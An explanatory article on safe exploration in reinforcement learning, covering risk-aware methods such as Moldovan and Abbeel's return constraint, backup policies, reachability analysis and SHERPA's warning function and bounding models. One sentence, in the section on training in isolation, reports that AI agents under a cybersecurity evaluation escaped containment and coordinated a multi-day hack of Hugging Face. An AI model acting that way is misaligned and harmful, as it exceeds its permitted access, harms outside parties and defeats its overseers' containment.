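# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: SHERPA and other risk-aware methods

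## Why exploration can do damage

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. Research on safe exploration concerns how such a system can try actions with unknown results without wrecking itself or hurting anyone nearby. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2014) point out that trial and error in dangerous tasks may lead to actions that damage the learning system. Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues (2018) present one response, SHERPA (Safety Handling Exploration with Risk Perception Algorithm), in *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers*. SHERPA is designed to permit an action only if it can find a way back to the neighbourhood of a state already visited.

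The learner in reinforcement learning is called an agent, and everything outside it is the environment. The two interact in steps. At each step the agent observes the current state, picks an action and receives a number, the reward, while the environment moves to a new state. For a drone the state might consist of position, speed and battery charge, and an action might be a command to the rotors. The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues (2016), in *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments*, list its five elements: the states, the actions, a transition law that depends only on the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ below 1. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected return from its state s:

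J(s, π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward twenty steps away has about 12% of the weight of an immediate one.

At the start the agent doesn't know the rewards or, in most cases, the transition law, so it has to try actions to learn their effects. If it always repeated the best action found so far, it would never discover a better one. A common compromise is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the best current estimate. Nunes (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis on drone control, notes that converging to the optimal policy requires visiting every state a very large number of times. This is harmless when no state is unsafe, but a low-flying drone can hit objects or people, and it can break when it falls.

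Harm during learning is separate from harm caused by the finished policy. An agent that learns on a real machine can do damage each time it crashes, even if its final policy is faultless. Crashes in a simulator are harmless, so when an agent trains there, only the final policy's behavior on the real machine matters.

### The cliff-walking task

In a textbook exercise, an agent walks across a grid from a start to a goal, both on the bottom row, and the squares between them are a cliff. Every step has a reward of −1, except a step into the cliff, which has a reward of −100 and puts the agent back at the start. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff.

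Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after action a in state s. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, Q-learning makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

where α is a step size and the maximum runs over the actions available in s′. SARSA puts Q(s′, a′) in place of the maximum, where a′ is the action the agent really takes next, random ones included.

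Suppose that ε is 0.1 and there are four possible moves. On an edge square, the agent steps off the cliff with probability 0.1 × ¼, or 2.5%. Q-learning's estimates assume that the best action always follows, so they leave out this risk and the edge route keeps the highest value. The cliff is usually ten squares wide, so an agent that walks along it falls on roughly 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%, of its crossings for as long as ε stays at 0.1. SARSA's estimates include the random steps. A 2.5% chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of about 2.5 on each edge square, or about 25 for the whole crossing, while walking one row further up takes only two extra steps, so the SARSA agent learns the longer path.

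If ε shrinks gradually to zero, both algorithms settle on the edge route, which is safe for an agent that never moves at random. All the damage from Q-learning therefore happens during learning. SARSA does better during this period, but it also has to fall before its table contains any information about the cliff. The exercise is also more forgiving than a real cliff, because the agent returns to the start after every fall.

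### Why a large penalty is not enough

Making the penalty bigger does not prevent the first accident, because the agent learns of the penalty by incurring it. It does not reliably prevent later accidents either. Nunes observes that a very negative reward punishes unsafe transitions harshly but does not stop them from occurring, which may be tolerable for a robot waiter that drops a few plates but not for an aircraft.

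The agent also maximises average reward, which a rare disaster barely changes. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, give the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes a crowd, and on average a bystander permanently wrecks the robot on one trip in a hundred. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns an average of about 89 points per trip (0.99 × 90) and the safe route earns 80, so an agent that maximises the average chooses the direct route. But a robot that always takes it has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips, and will almost certainly be destroyed eventually.

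Part of the problem is the short horizon. Over 23 or more trips, the safe route has the higher expected total because a destroyed robot earns nothing afterwards, so a designer who scores whole working lives instead of single trips would get the right answer. If the designer keeps scoring single trips, a penalty for destruction can still deter the robot, but it has to exceed 910 points. If the chance of destruction were one in 100,000, the penalty would have to be about a million. The designer would therefore need to know the probability of the accident in advance, and with any finite penalty the agent will still accept some level of risk in exchange for speed.

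The problem in Baumann and colleagues' second example persists over longer horizons. An agent starts with 100 points and repeatedly bets its whole total on a fair coin. Heads adds 50% and tails takes away 40%, so the expected total grows by 5% a round. After two rounds, the four equally likely outcomes are 225, 90, 90 and 36 points. Their mean is just over 110, but three of the four are losses. A typical agent's total shrinks by about 5% a round, and almost every agent ends up near zero while a shrinking fraction hold enormous totals. When researchers trained PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on a version in which the agent chooses how much to stake, it bet less recklessly but still lost points over time. A constraint on expected cost, a common alternative to a penalty, also applies to an average rather than to what happens to a single machine.

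### Fatal and lead-to-fatal states

For these reasons, the 2016 paper by Mannucci and colleagues separates danger from reward. It adds to the decision process a function F that marks each state as fatal or not. A fatal state is one the agent must never reach, whatever reward might follow. The definition is deliberately broad, covering harm to the agent (a crash), an end to its task (an empty battery) and harm to its surroundings (an injured person). The agent does not know F, but it has risk perception, a warning signal that indicates whether a fatal state lies within a known range of its current state.

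An agent that avoids fatal states only one step ahead can still end up in one, because a state can be harmless in itself and yet lead to a fatal state whatever the agent does next. Roboticists met this problem first, and Fraichard and Asama (2003), in *Inevitable Collision States*, defined an inevitable collision state as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. The definition accounts for the robot's dynamics and for both fixed and moving obstacles. Steven LaValle's planning textbook, in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a large wall, which it can no longer avoid by braking or steering.

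The set of such states grows with speed. A vehicle that can only brake, with deceleration b, needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop from speed v, so every state closer to the wall than that is doomed. If b is 8 m/s², the doomed strip is about half a metre deep at 10 km/h and 48 metres deep at 100 km/h.

Mannucci and colleagues adapted the idea by treating fatal states as the obstacles. A lead-to-fatal state is not itself fatal, but every possible future from it reaches a fatal state. Risk perception does not detect these states. In the braking example, a sensor with a ten-metre range gives the slow vehicle ample warning but warns the fast one 38 metres too late. A model that predicts the consequences of actions helps, but if the model is uncertain, the set of predicted states grows with each step, and predictions far ahead soon provide little information.

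Earlier work at Siemens on industrial plants made the same distinction. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a set threshold, and a state "supercritical" if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition never follows. This is slightly wider than lead-to-fatal, because where chance plays a part, an agent may still escape a supercritical state by luck. Their test case is a simplified gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. In their equations, a state with fuel at 0.95 and humming at 2 earns a reward of about 3.5, well above the threshold of −1, so an agent that judged the state by its reward would rate it as excellent. But fuel can fall by only 0.05 per step. Even if the agent cuts it every time, humming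 climbs to 3.6, then 6.1, then 9.8, and the third transition is fatal, with a reward of about −1.15.

### The return condition

Checking every possible future of a state is rarely feasible, but finding a single way back is easier and sufficient. If the agent can get from its present state to one that is not lead-to-fatal without passing through a fatal state, then the present state is not lead-to-fatal either. The return condition requires that the agent can always get back to states it has been in. This is technically called ergodicity, though Baumann and colleagues use that word mainly for rewards, when one agent's long-run average equals the average over many agents.

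Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, made the condition the basis of a method. They noted that most exploration algorithms with good theoretical guarantees assume an ergodic environment, one in which every state is reachable from every other, so that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Authors tend to present this as a harmless technicality. A helicopter that has crashed cannot fly home, however, and a skier who descends into a valley without a lift cannot get back up. (The skier's case also shows that a state can break the return condition and not be fatal.)

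Since some risk of breakage is nearly always present, Moldovan and Abbeel ask for return with a probability of at least δ, the safety level. The agent starts from a home state s₀ and follows an exploration policy π_o until a random recall time T. It then switches to a return policy π_r. The exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy exists for which

E_β E[B] ≥ δ

where B is 1 if the agent gets home and 0 if it does not. The inner average runs over chance events along the way. The outer one runs over β, the agent's belief about which transition law is the true one.

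The definition takes this form because three simpler ones fail. A list of safe states and actions is inadequate because a safe and an unsafe policy may take the same action in the same state and differ only in what they do afterwards or how often they take that action. Requiring only that some way back exists in each possible world is also inadequate. If the road home leads up in one world and left in another, and the agent cannot tell which world it is in, it can be certain that a road exists and still not find it. Finally, averaging the possible transition laws into one and planning with that can make an unsafe policy look safe.

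Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known for every case. They therefore used a stricter condition that is tractable. It estimates the probability of returning from the averaged transition law, then subtracts a penalty for every action whose outcome is uncertain. They proved that this estimate never exceeds the true probability. The algorithm first computes the best policy for returning from every state, then finds the exploration policy that gathers the most new information while keeping the estimate at δ or above. After each step it updates its belief and plans again.

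They tested it in simulation on a map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could only climb slopes of up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it could not leave. The table gives the results after 15,000 time steps. The middle column shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, and higher is better.

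| Safety level in Moldovan and Abbeel's test | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

The unconstrained rover did worst because it soon got stuck in a crater. Safety therefore helped even when judged only by how much the rover explored, although among the constrained runs a looser limit let it learn more. Planning on the averaged law alone, with the level set at 0.98, did as badly as using no constraint.

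The guarantee is only as good as the belief β that the designer supplies, and a level of 1.0 was unattainable on this terrain. The published algorithm also treats the current state as the new home each time it plans, so the permitted risk of 1 − δ applies to each plan separately and can add up over a long run. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) introduced a later method, SafeMDP, which offers similar guarantees of return with less computation, for environments with deterministic transitions.

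### A theorem about agents that try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a result that suggests the problem will not fade as learning algorithms improve. It concerns very general agents, which cannot rule out in advance any environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every one of these environments, the value of its policy converges with probability 1 to the best value attainable from its current situation. This is a modest demand, because even an agent at the bottom of a pit meets it if no other policy could do better from there.

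The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, the No Heaven Assumption. It states that, with rewards between 0 and 1, no course of action has a value that approaches 1, which would mean near-perfect reward from then on. Under that assumption, every event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible when recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability stop recurring. If the event is the agent's destruction, then the agent is either destroyed or ends up permanently unable to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, reasoning that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it became unable to harm itself.

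The proof relies on a lemma that an agent must try everything infinitely often if it is to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Suppose such an agent attempts a dangerous manoeuvre seven times and never again, although the opportunity keeps coming up. Some computable environment matches the true one in every observation so far, but gives maximal reward for ever once the agent makes an eighth attempt. In that environment the manoeuvre has a value of 1, while the agent's value stays below 1 because it never makes the attempt. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the premise. The same argument works for any finite number of attempts. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least p, it survives n attempts with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

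A slightly weaker version of the result holds for agents that are optimal only on average over time. The result also applies to some existing designs without the No Heaven Assumption, including an agent based on Thompson sampling. This agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis about its environment at random and acts as if it were true.

The theorem doesn't say when the disaster will happen, so an agent that runs for only a short time may well finish first. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that give up asymptotic optimality. A Bayesian agent, which weighs each action by its beliefs, may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of ½, and the other either gives 0 forever or switches permanently from 0 to 1 at an unknown time. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once early on has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5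 for never trying it. After a failed try at step 100, the agent is about 99% sure that the second action will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent does better not to try again.

They propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor do the exploring. Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. However, it may never find the best policy, and it needs a mentor who can be trusted not to cause the disaster.

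Prior knowledge is another way to avoid this result. The lemma depends on the agent having to allow for an environment in which the eighth attempt leads to paradise. If a designer can specify in advance limits on how far an aircraft's response to its controls may deviate from a model, those limits exclude most such environments, and the theorem no longer applies. Whether the exploration is safe then depends on whether the limits are correct.

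## Choosing a method by what is known in advance

Any method that prevents the first accident relies on something the designer has beforehand, such as a simulator, a safe controller or a model with known limits on its error. The table lists the main possibilities. A designer who has several of these can combine them. For example, a drone might learn in simulation first and then practise outdoors with a fallback controller.

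| Available in advance | What it permits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A simulator or an isolated test environment | Free trial and error there, then transfer to the real system | The policy may fail where the simulation is wrong, and the isolation may fail |
| A trusted controller | A fallback that takes over in unfamiliar states | The controller must be safe wherever the agent might need it |
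| A function that marks unsafe actions | A safety filter that replaces those actions | Someone has to specify the function correctly, usually with a model of the system |
| A model with known error bounds and a map of the forbidden states | Reachability analysis, which finds every state from which some control can still guarantee safety | Computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables |
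| A model with known error bounds and a sensor that warns of nearby danger | SHERPA, which looks for a short way back before each action | The search runs at every step and may find nothing |
| A few safe states, and danger that changes smoothly from state to state | Gaussian-process methods, which infer the risk of neighbouring states | An abrupt danger can break the smoothness assumption |
| Records of past operation or past failures | A learned estimate of which actions are risky | The estimate is unreliable where the records are thin |
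| None of these | A changed objective, such as a limit on expected harm | Accidents continue until the agent has learned from them |

### Changing the objective or the exploration

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) divides methods into two groups. The first changes the objective, so that the agent maximises something other than its average return. The second keeps the objective and changes how the agent explores.

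A new objective can take several forms. Under a worst-case criterion, the agent prefers the policy whose worst outcome is best. García and Fernández reproduce an example by Heger in which one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst possible return of 44 + 2γ, while the other has 310 + 2γ for both. The agent therefore chooses the second policy, which lowers its expected return by 1 but raises its worst possible return by 266. A risk-sensitive criterion weighs the return against a measure of risk, such as the variance of the return or the probability of entering a forbidden state. Under a constrained criterion, the agent maximises the return subject to a limit on the expected value of some other quantity.

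Heger's learning rule for the worst case illustrates why such methods do little for a beginner. It changes the Q-learning update to

Q̂(s, a) ← min[Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, ·)]

so an estimate can fall but never rise. One bad outcome lowers the value of an action permanently. This makes the agent very cautious later on, and Gaskett found the rule extremely pessimistic in a cliff world with random outcomes. But like a large penalty, the rule cannot prevent the first accident. According to García and Fernández, most methods that change the objective visit dangerous states repeatedly before they learn to avoid them.

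Some measures of risk, such as the variance of the return and the worst-case return, can also fail to distinguish a dangerous policy from a safe one. In a grid world by Geibel and Wysotzki, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends if it enters an error state. An agent that heads straight for an error state nearly always earns 0, so its return varies no more than that of an agent that heads for the goal. The worst-case return is 0 under every policy because moves go astray with probability 0.21.

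Changing how the agent explores can protect it as soon as learning starts, provided the designer has prior knowledge to build in. The designer can initialise the agent from a teacher's examples. The winners of a 2009 helicopter-hovering competition did this by starting an evolutionary search from several teachers' policies. The designer can also record demonstrations, fit a model to them and compute a policy offline. Both approaches leave the agent without guidance in states the teacher never visited. A teacher who stays available during learning can fill that gap. However, García and Fernández warn that many methods of this kind judge risk from the current state alone, when it may already be too late to react. They also cover methods that use a risk score to guide exploration, but the agent has to learn the score first.

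The two groups overlap, because a new objective also changes which actions the agent tries. For instance, García and Fernández classify Moldovan and Abbeel's rover method as a constrained objective, although it restricts exploration from the start. It matters more to a designer whether a method has any information about danger before the agent's first action than which group it belongs to.

Records of past operation can supply some of the knowledge a method needs. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) fit a linear model to logs of arbitrary past actions. They then add a safety layer to the policy, which uses the model to correct proposed actions that would break a constraint. Because the model is linear, an exact formula gives the correction without a search. The method suits machines that respond smoothly to their controls, such as the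 data-centre cooling units that Dalal and colleagues mention. A list of past crashes alone is much less useful because it contains little information about which actions would have been safe. A designer who has only such a list may have to accept some accidents and use constrained learning to limit their average number.

### Training in simulation or isolation

Simulation makes crashes harmless, and it is also fast. In *Virtual Reinforcement Learning for Balancing an Inverted Pendulum in Real Time*, Bates (2021) completed training orders of magnitude faster than would have been possible on the real apparatus. *Machine Learning*, an introductory article from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, attributes the field's heavy reliance on simulators and controlled settings to the random actions that agents take when they explore.

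The first weakness is mismatch between the simulator and reality. García and Fernández note that what an agent learns in simulation often does not carry over directly, and that heavy optimisation tends to exploit the simulator's simplifications. Suppose a simulated vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², but the real one manages only 4 m/s² on a wet road. If the reward favours speed, the agent will learn to brake as late as it can. If it starts braking 49 metres from a wall at 100 km/h, it stops just in time in the simulator but hits the wall at about 70 km/h on the real road.

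A better simulator reduces the problem. Bates closed the gap for a pendulum with a physically accurate model and did not need domain randomisation, the common practice of training on many randomly altered versions of a simulator. But a pendulum has simple physics, and a drone in gusty wind is harder to model as accurately. An agent that keeps learning after the transfer also needs other protection, because it explores on the real machine.

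Isolation means letting the agent act for real in a place where it can do little harm, such as a caged area for a robot or a computer without network access for a software agent. But containment can fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

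### A trusted controller

Many industrial plants already have a controller that is safe but inefficient. Hans and colleagues built their method around such a controller, which they call the backup policy. This policy is a fixed rule that covers every state, whereas a backup in SHERPA is a short sequence of actions for one situation.

Hans and colleagues call a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee safety from it. A state is critical if it still has a safe way out, but at least one of its actions is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state. All other states are safe. The backup policy must lead from any critical state to a safe one in a finite number of steps, without any fatal transitions. Exploration must also begin in a safe state.

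The second component is a safety function, which rates an action before the agent tries it. The rating R_min(s, a) is the lowest reward the agent would receive if it took action a in state s and then followed the backup policy. If the rating is below the danger threshold, the agent must not take the action.

In the turbine example, suppose fuel is at 0.8 and humming is at 1.5, and the backup policy cuts the fuel whenever it is above 0.4 and raises it otherwise. Holding the fuel steady earns an immediate reward of 2.36, far above the threshold of −1. But even if the backup policy then takes over, the reward is −1.71 at the fifth cut and −1.92 at its lowest. Cutting the fuel immediately earns slightly less at first (2.07), but the reward never drops below −0.13. The agent may therefore cut the fuel but may not hold it steady.

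Mannucci and colleagues list the safety function among the things that Hans and colleagues' method needs in advance. But Hans and colleagues thought that a designer could hardly ever specify one, and their agent estimated it from its own data. After trying an action and handing over to the backup policy, the agent recorded the lowest reward that followed. A quadratic function fitted to these records then rated untried actions. The method's safety depends on these extrapolated ratings, and Hans and colleagues left the size of the errors in them as an open question.

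If no trusted controller exists, the designer can derive one from observations of the plant. Ordinary reinforcement learning won't do, because the policy with the highest total reward may be unsafe. Hans and colleagues instead solve

Q_min(s, a) = min over s′ of min[R(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Q_min(s′, a′)]

where s′ ranges over the possible next states. The value of an action is now the lowest reward still to come, and the backup policy picks the action for which this is highest.

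The agent explores in levels. The starting state has level 0, and any new state the agent discovers by trying an action is one level higher than the state it came from. States discovered while the backup policy is in control have the same level as the state before them. The agent tries every action rated safe at one level before moving to the next, so the explored area grows gradually outwards.

Hans and colleagues ran two simulated experiments, one with a given backup policy and one with a policy learned from 324 of a teacher's transitions. Neither produced a fatal transition, and both covered much of the area that was safe to explore. The learned policy was less safe than it could have been, so the agent rejected actions unnecessarily early and explored less. In both cases, one standard learning algorithm still reached the optimal average reward of 1.166 using the collected data.

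The turbine has only two state variables and three actions. García and Fernández object that trying every safe action in every state becomes intractable in larger problems. It can also be hard to find one policy that is safe everywhere. "Fly straight back to base" is a good rule over an open field, but it fails when a wall is in the way. García and Fernández's PI-SRL algorithm also needs a safe policy to start from, since it makes small random changes to a safe baseline controller.

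Recent methods extend the use of a trusted controller or remove the need to supply one. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Coros and Krause, 2026) uses existing policies both to keep exploration safe and to guide it towards promising regions. Its algorithm, SOOPER, plans in a simulated environment where an episode ends as soon as the prior policy takes over, and it provably learns a near-optimal policy. The method in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines several backup policies with one that the agent learns, which enlarges the region where it can explore safely. *RECREG* (2026), a shield that overrides a learner's unsafe actions, trains its backup policy alongside the task policy, so the designer does not have to supply one.

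A designer may also be able to mark unsafe actions directly. García and Fernández describe a method by Geramifard and colleagues in which a function classifies each proposed action as safe or unsafe, and a teacher's action replaces any unsafe one. The function needs a list of forbidden states and at least a partial model of the system to predict whether an action leads to one of those states. Errors in the list or the model can let a dangerous action through.

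### A model with known error bounds

Engineers often have equations of motion and a bound on the equations' error, but no controller that is safe everywhere. In 2011, Jeremy Gillula and Claire Tomlin proposed using this knowledge to build a controller that overrides the learning algorithm only when safety is at stake. Gillula's 2013 Stanford thesis, *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis*, demonstrates the method on a simulated pendulum and on a real quadrotor, which had to keep a ground vehicle in view while it learned how the vehicle moved.

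Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, a later paper with Gillula and Tomlin among its authors, set out the calculation. The state x changes according to

ẋ = h(x) + g(x)u + d

where h and g are the known parts of the dynamics, u is the control and d is a disturbance. The designer does not know d but can specify a set D that contains it. The designer also specifies the region K that the system must never leave.

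The analysis treats control as a game against the worst disturbance in D. It assigns each state x a value V(x), the smallest margin to the edge of K that the system will ever have under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. The learner may take any action while V is positive. When V falls to zero, the second controller applies the safest action until V is positive again.

For a vehicle at distance y from a wall, travelling towards it at speed v, the value has a simple form. If the brakes provide a deceleration b and the disturbance can take away at most D of it,

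V = y − v²/(2(b − D))

This is the distance left when the vehicle stops in the worst case. At 100 km/h, with b at 8 m/s² and no disturbance, the controller must intervene 48 metres from the wall, as in the earlier braking example. With D at 2 m/s² it must intervene at 64 metres, and with D at 4 m/s² at 96 metres. A more cautious bound therefore leaves less room to learn, and Akametalu and colleagues note that the safe region can be empty when the bounds are very conservative.

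The safety guarantee no longer holds if the assumed bound on disturbances is too narrow. Akametalu and colleagues tested this on a real quadrotor, which followed a preset path up and down a room with no learner in control. They made the assumed disturbance ten times smaller than in an earlier test. Under the standard reachability method, the quadrotor then left the safe region several times and hit the ground twice. A modified version compared the measured disturbance with the model, shrank the safe region when the two disagreed, and had no collisions.

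In *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, Gillula and Tomlin (2012) had already tried to avoid both errors by estimating the disturbance during operation and periodically recomputing the safe region. Their quadrotor learned to control its altitude in real flight and eventually outperformed the controller they had tuned by hand.

The other drawback is the amount of computation required. The usual method divides the state space into a grid, and with 100 points per variable the grid has 100 million points for four variables and a trillion for six. According to *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, one calculation for a four-variable system took three days, and exact computation is intractable above five variables. Faster techniques have since raised the limit for some systems. Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) handle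 a ten-dimensional model of a quadcopter in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*.

### What SHERPA drops and what it keeps

Mannucci and colleagues designed SHERPA for an agent that has no backup policy valid everywhere and no map of the forbidden states. Before each action, SHERPA searches for a backup that serves as a temporary safety function for the current situation. The search covers only the near future from the current state, so it does not require analysing the whole state space beforehand.

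| Needed beforehand | Hans and colleagues | Gillula and Tomlin | SHERPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safe policy for all states | Yes, given or learned from safe data | No, the analysis computes one | No |
| Knowledge of where danger lies | A reward threshold that identifies damage | The full set of forbidden states | A warning signal with a known range |
| A model of the dynamics | No | Yes, with bounded error | Yes, with bounded error |
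| Analysis of the whole state space | No | Yes | No |

The 2016 paper by Mannucci and colleagues assumes a bounding model, a warning signal, and fatal states that stay the same over time, so its claim that the approach does not rely on "any hypothesis on the system at hand" is an overstatement. The bounding model plays the same role as Gillula and Tomlin's set D. An error in the model can invalidate SHERPA's predictions, just as an error in D invalidates a reachability guarantee.

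SHERPA also gives something up. Reachability analysis finds every state from which safe control is possible, so it can allow the learner the greatest freedom that the bounds permit. SHERPA accepts only routes that lead back near states already visited, and it rejects an action if it cannot find one, even if a safe route exists elsewhere. With a backup policy like that of Hans and colleagues, the agent always has something to fall back on, whereas a SHERPA search can come up empty. (SafeMDP, the Gaussian-process method in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, does without a backup policy too, but needs a set of safe states to start from.)

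If a plant already has a controller that is safe over its whole operating range, the method of Hans and colleagues requires less modelling than SHERPA. For a system with few variables and known obstacles, reachability analysis gives a stronger guarantee. SHERPA best suits a vehicle that enters unmapped surroundings with a range sensor and a rough model whose error bounds are known.

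## Preparing the warning signal, the model bounds and the distance measure

Before SHERPA can run, the designer must supply a warning signal, bounds on the model's errors and a measure of how close two states are. The simulated quadrotor in the 2016 paper by Mannucci and colleagues is an example for all three. It flies in a square room 10 m wide, at up to 1.2 m/s forwards or backwards. Pitching changes its speed at a rate between 0.24 and 0.6 m/s², and it turns at 45 to 60 degrees per second. The controller is given these ranges but not the exact values. It works in steps of 0.5 s and receives a warning within 2.5 m of any wall.

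### The warning function

The warning function W expresses risk perception as a number, 1 if there is danger within range and 0 if there is none. A value of 1 does not show where the danger is. The term comes from *SHERPA* (2015), the original paper on the algorithm, by Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues. The signal can come from a distance sensor, a simple alarm or a human expert.

A value of 0 is more informative, because it clears the whole area within range. The algorithm then adds every state in that area to the known safe set, as Pollack (2019) explains in *Safe Curriculum Learning for Primary Flight Control*, a thesis that tests SHERPA on several simulated systems. In the quadrotor's room, a first reading at the centre clears a circle of radius 2.5 m. W stays at 0 wherever the quadrotor is more than 2.5 m from every wall, and the circles cleared from those positions together cover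 about 95% of the floor, leaving only the corners unknown. Nearer to a wall, W is 1 and the signal adds nothing to the set.

To set up W, the designer lists the kinds of danger to watch for. The designer does not have to specify where the fatal states are, but Pollack notes that SHERPA does assume this list is given. For the quadrotor, the only danger on the list is hitting a wall. The 2016 paper's other test, in which an aircraft has to hold its altitude without stalling, needs two. Its warning comes on within 30 ft of either altitude limit, or when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) is within 6° of either limit. If the designer forgets a danger, W stays at 0 near it and SHERPA adds fatal states to the known safe set.

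The range also has to allow for sensor error. If a distance sensor can read up to 0.2 m too far, W has to switch on at a reading of 2.7 m to guarantee a warning at 2.5 m. The agent must start where W is 0, since otherwise it has no cleared area to move in. Because the rule only adds states, the method requires dangers to stay in place. If a person walks into an area that the quadrotor cleared earlier, the area remains in the set.

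A longer range can be worse. In a corridor less than 5 m wide, a quadrotor with a 2.5 m range would always be close enough to a wall to trigger the warning, so it would never clear any new area.

Because W does not depend on how the agent is moving, the known safe set can include lead-to-fatal states. Suppose the quadrotor hovers 2.6 m from a wall. W is 0, so SHERPA adds every state within 2.5 m of the quadrotor to the known safe set. In one of these states, the quadrotor is 0.2 m from the wall and flying straight at it at 1.2 m/s. This state is not fatal, but the quadrotor needs 1.2 m to stop even with the strongest possible braking. The Delft papers call the known safe set the safe state space, which is misleading because a clear signal shows only that a state is not fatal, and the agent may still be unable to survive from it.

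### The bounding model

An ordinary model predicts one next state. A bounding model Δ predicts a set of them, and the set must contain the true next state x′ for every state x and action u:

x′ ∈ Δ(x, u)

The Delft papers build such sets with interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. To add two ranges, one adds the lower ends and the upper ends. To subtract one from another, one pairs opposite ends:

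[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

Suppose the quadrotor flies at 1.0 m/s and brakes for one step of 0.5 s. It loses 0.5 × [0.24, 0.6], or [0.12, 0.30], so its new speed lies in [0.70, 0.88]. To predict a second step, the model starts from this range and subtracts another [0.12, 0.30] to get [0.40, 0.76]. The predicted set therefore widens at every step, which Mannucci and colleagues call bloating. The table continues the calculation to five steps, the longest prediction in their simulations. These numbers and the stopping distances further on are illustrative calculations based on the paper's figures and do not appear in the paper itself. They ignore steering and the time it takes to change pitch.

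| Time spent braking from 1.0 m/s | Predicted speed (m/s) | Spread in speed (m/s) | Predicted distance covered (m) | Spread in distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.70 to 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.43 to 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 s | 0.40 to 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.70 to 0.88 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 s | 0.10 to 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.83 to 1.23 | 0.41 |
| 2.0 s | −0.20 to 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.80 to 1.52 | 0.72 |
| 2.5 s | −0.50 to 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.63 to 1.75 | 1.13 |

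The spread in speed grows in proportion to time, and the spread in distance grows with the square of time. After five steps, the model can no longer predict whether the quadrotor is moving forwards or backwards. Very short predictions are also of little use, because a slow system may barely have responded. The 2016 simulations therefore considered only action sequences of three to five steps.

The way the designer expresses the uncertainty also affects how fast the set grows. Pollack worked with a chain of three masses joined by springs and dampers, and at first used a linear model,

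Δ(x, u) = [A]x + [B]u

in which each entry of the matrices A and B could be off by the same percentage. The prediction then applies this percentage again at every step. Take a single quantity that in reality stays constant, so that A is 1. With an error of ±1%, its predicted value after 60 steps, the longest backup Pollack allowed, lies between 0.55 and 1.8 times the starting value. With ±25%, the upper end is over 600,000 times the starting value.

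It is usually better to put the uncertainty on physical quantities, such as the stiffness of a spring, because an error there has only a small effect over one short step. Pollack did this in later experiments, with ±25% on the spring and damper constants. In those experiments, SHERPA also made its predictions with ten models drawn at random from the permitted range instead of with intervals. This gives tighter predictions, but the true system may behave more extremely than all ten models, so the guarantee is only probabilistic.

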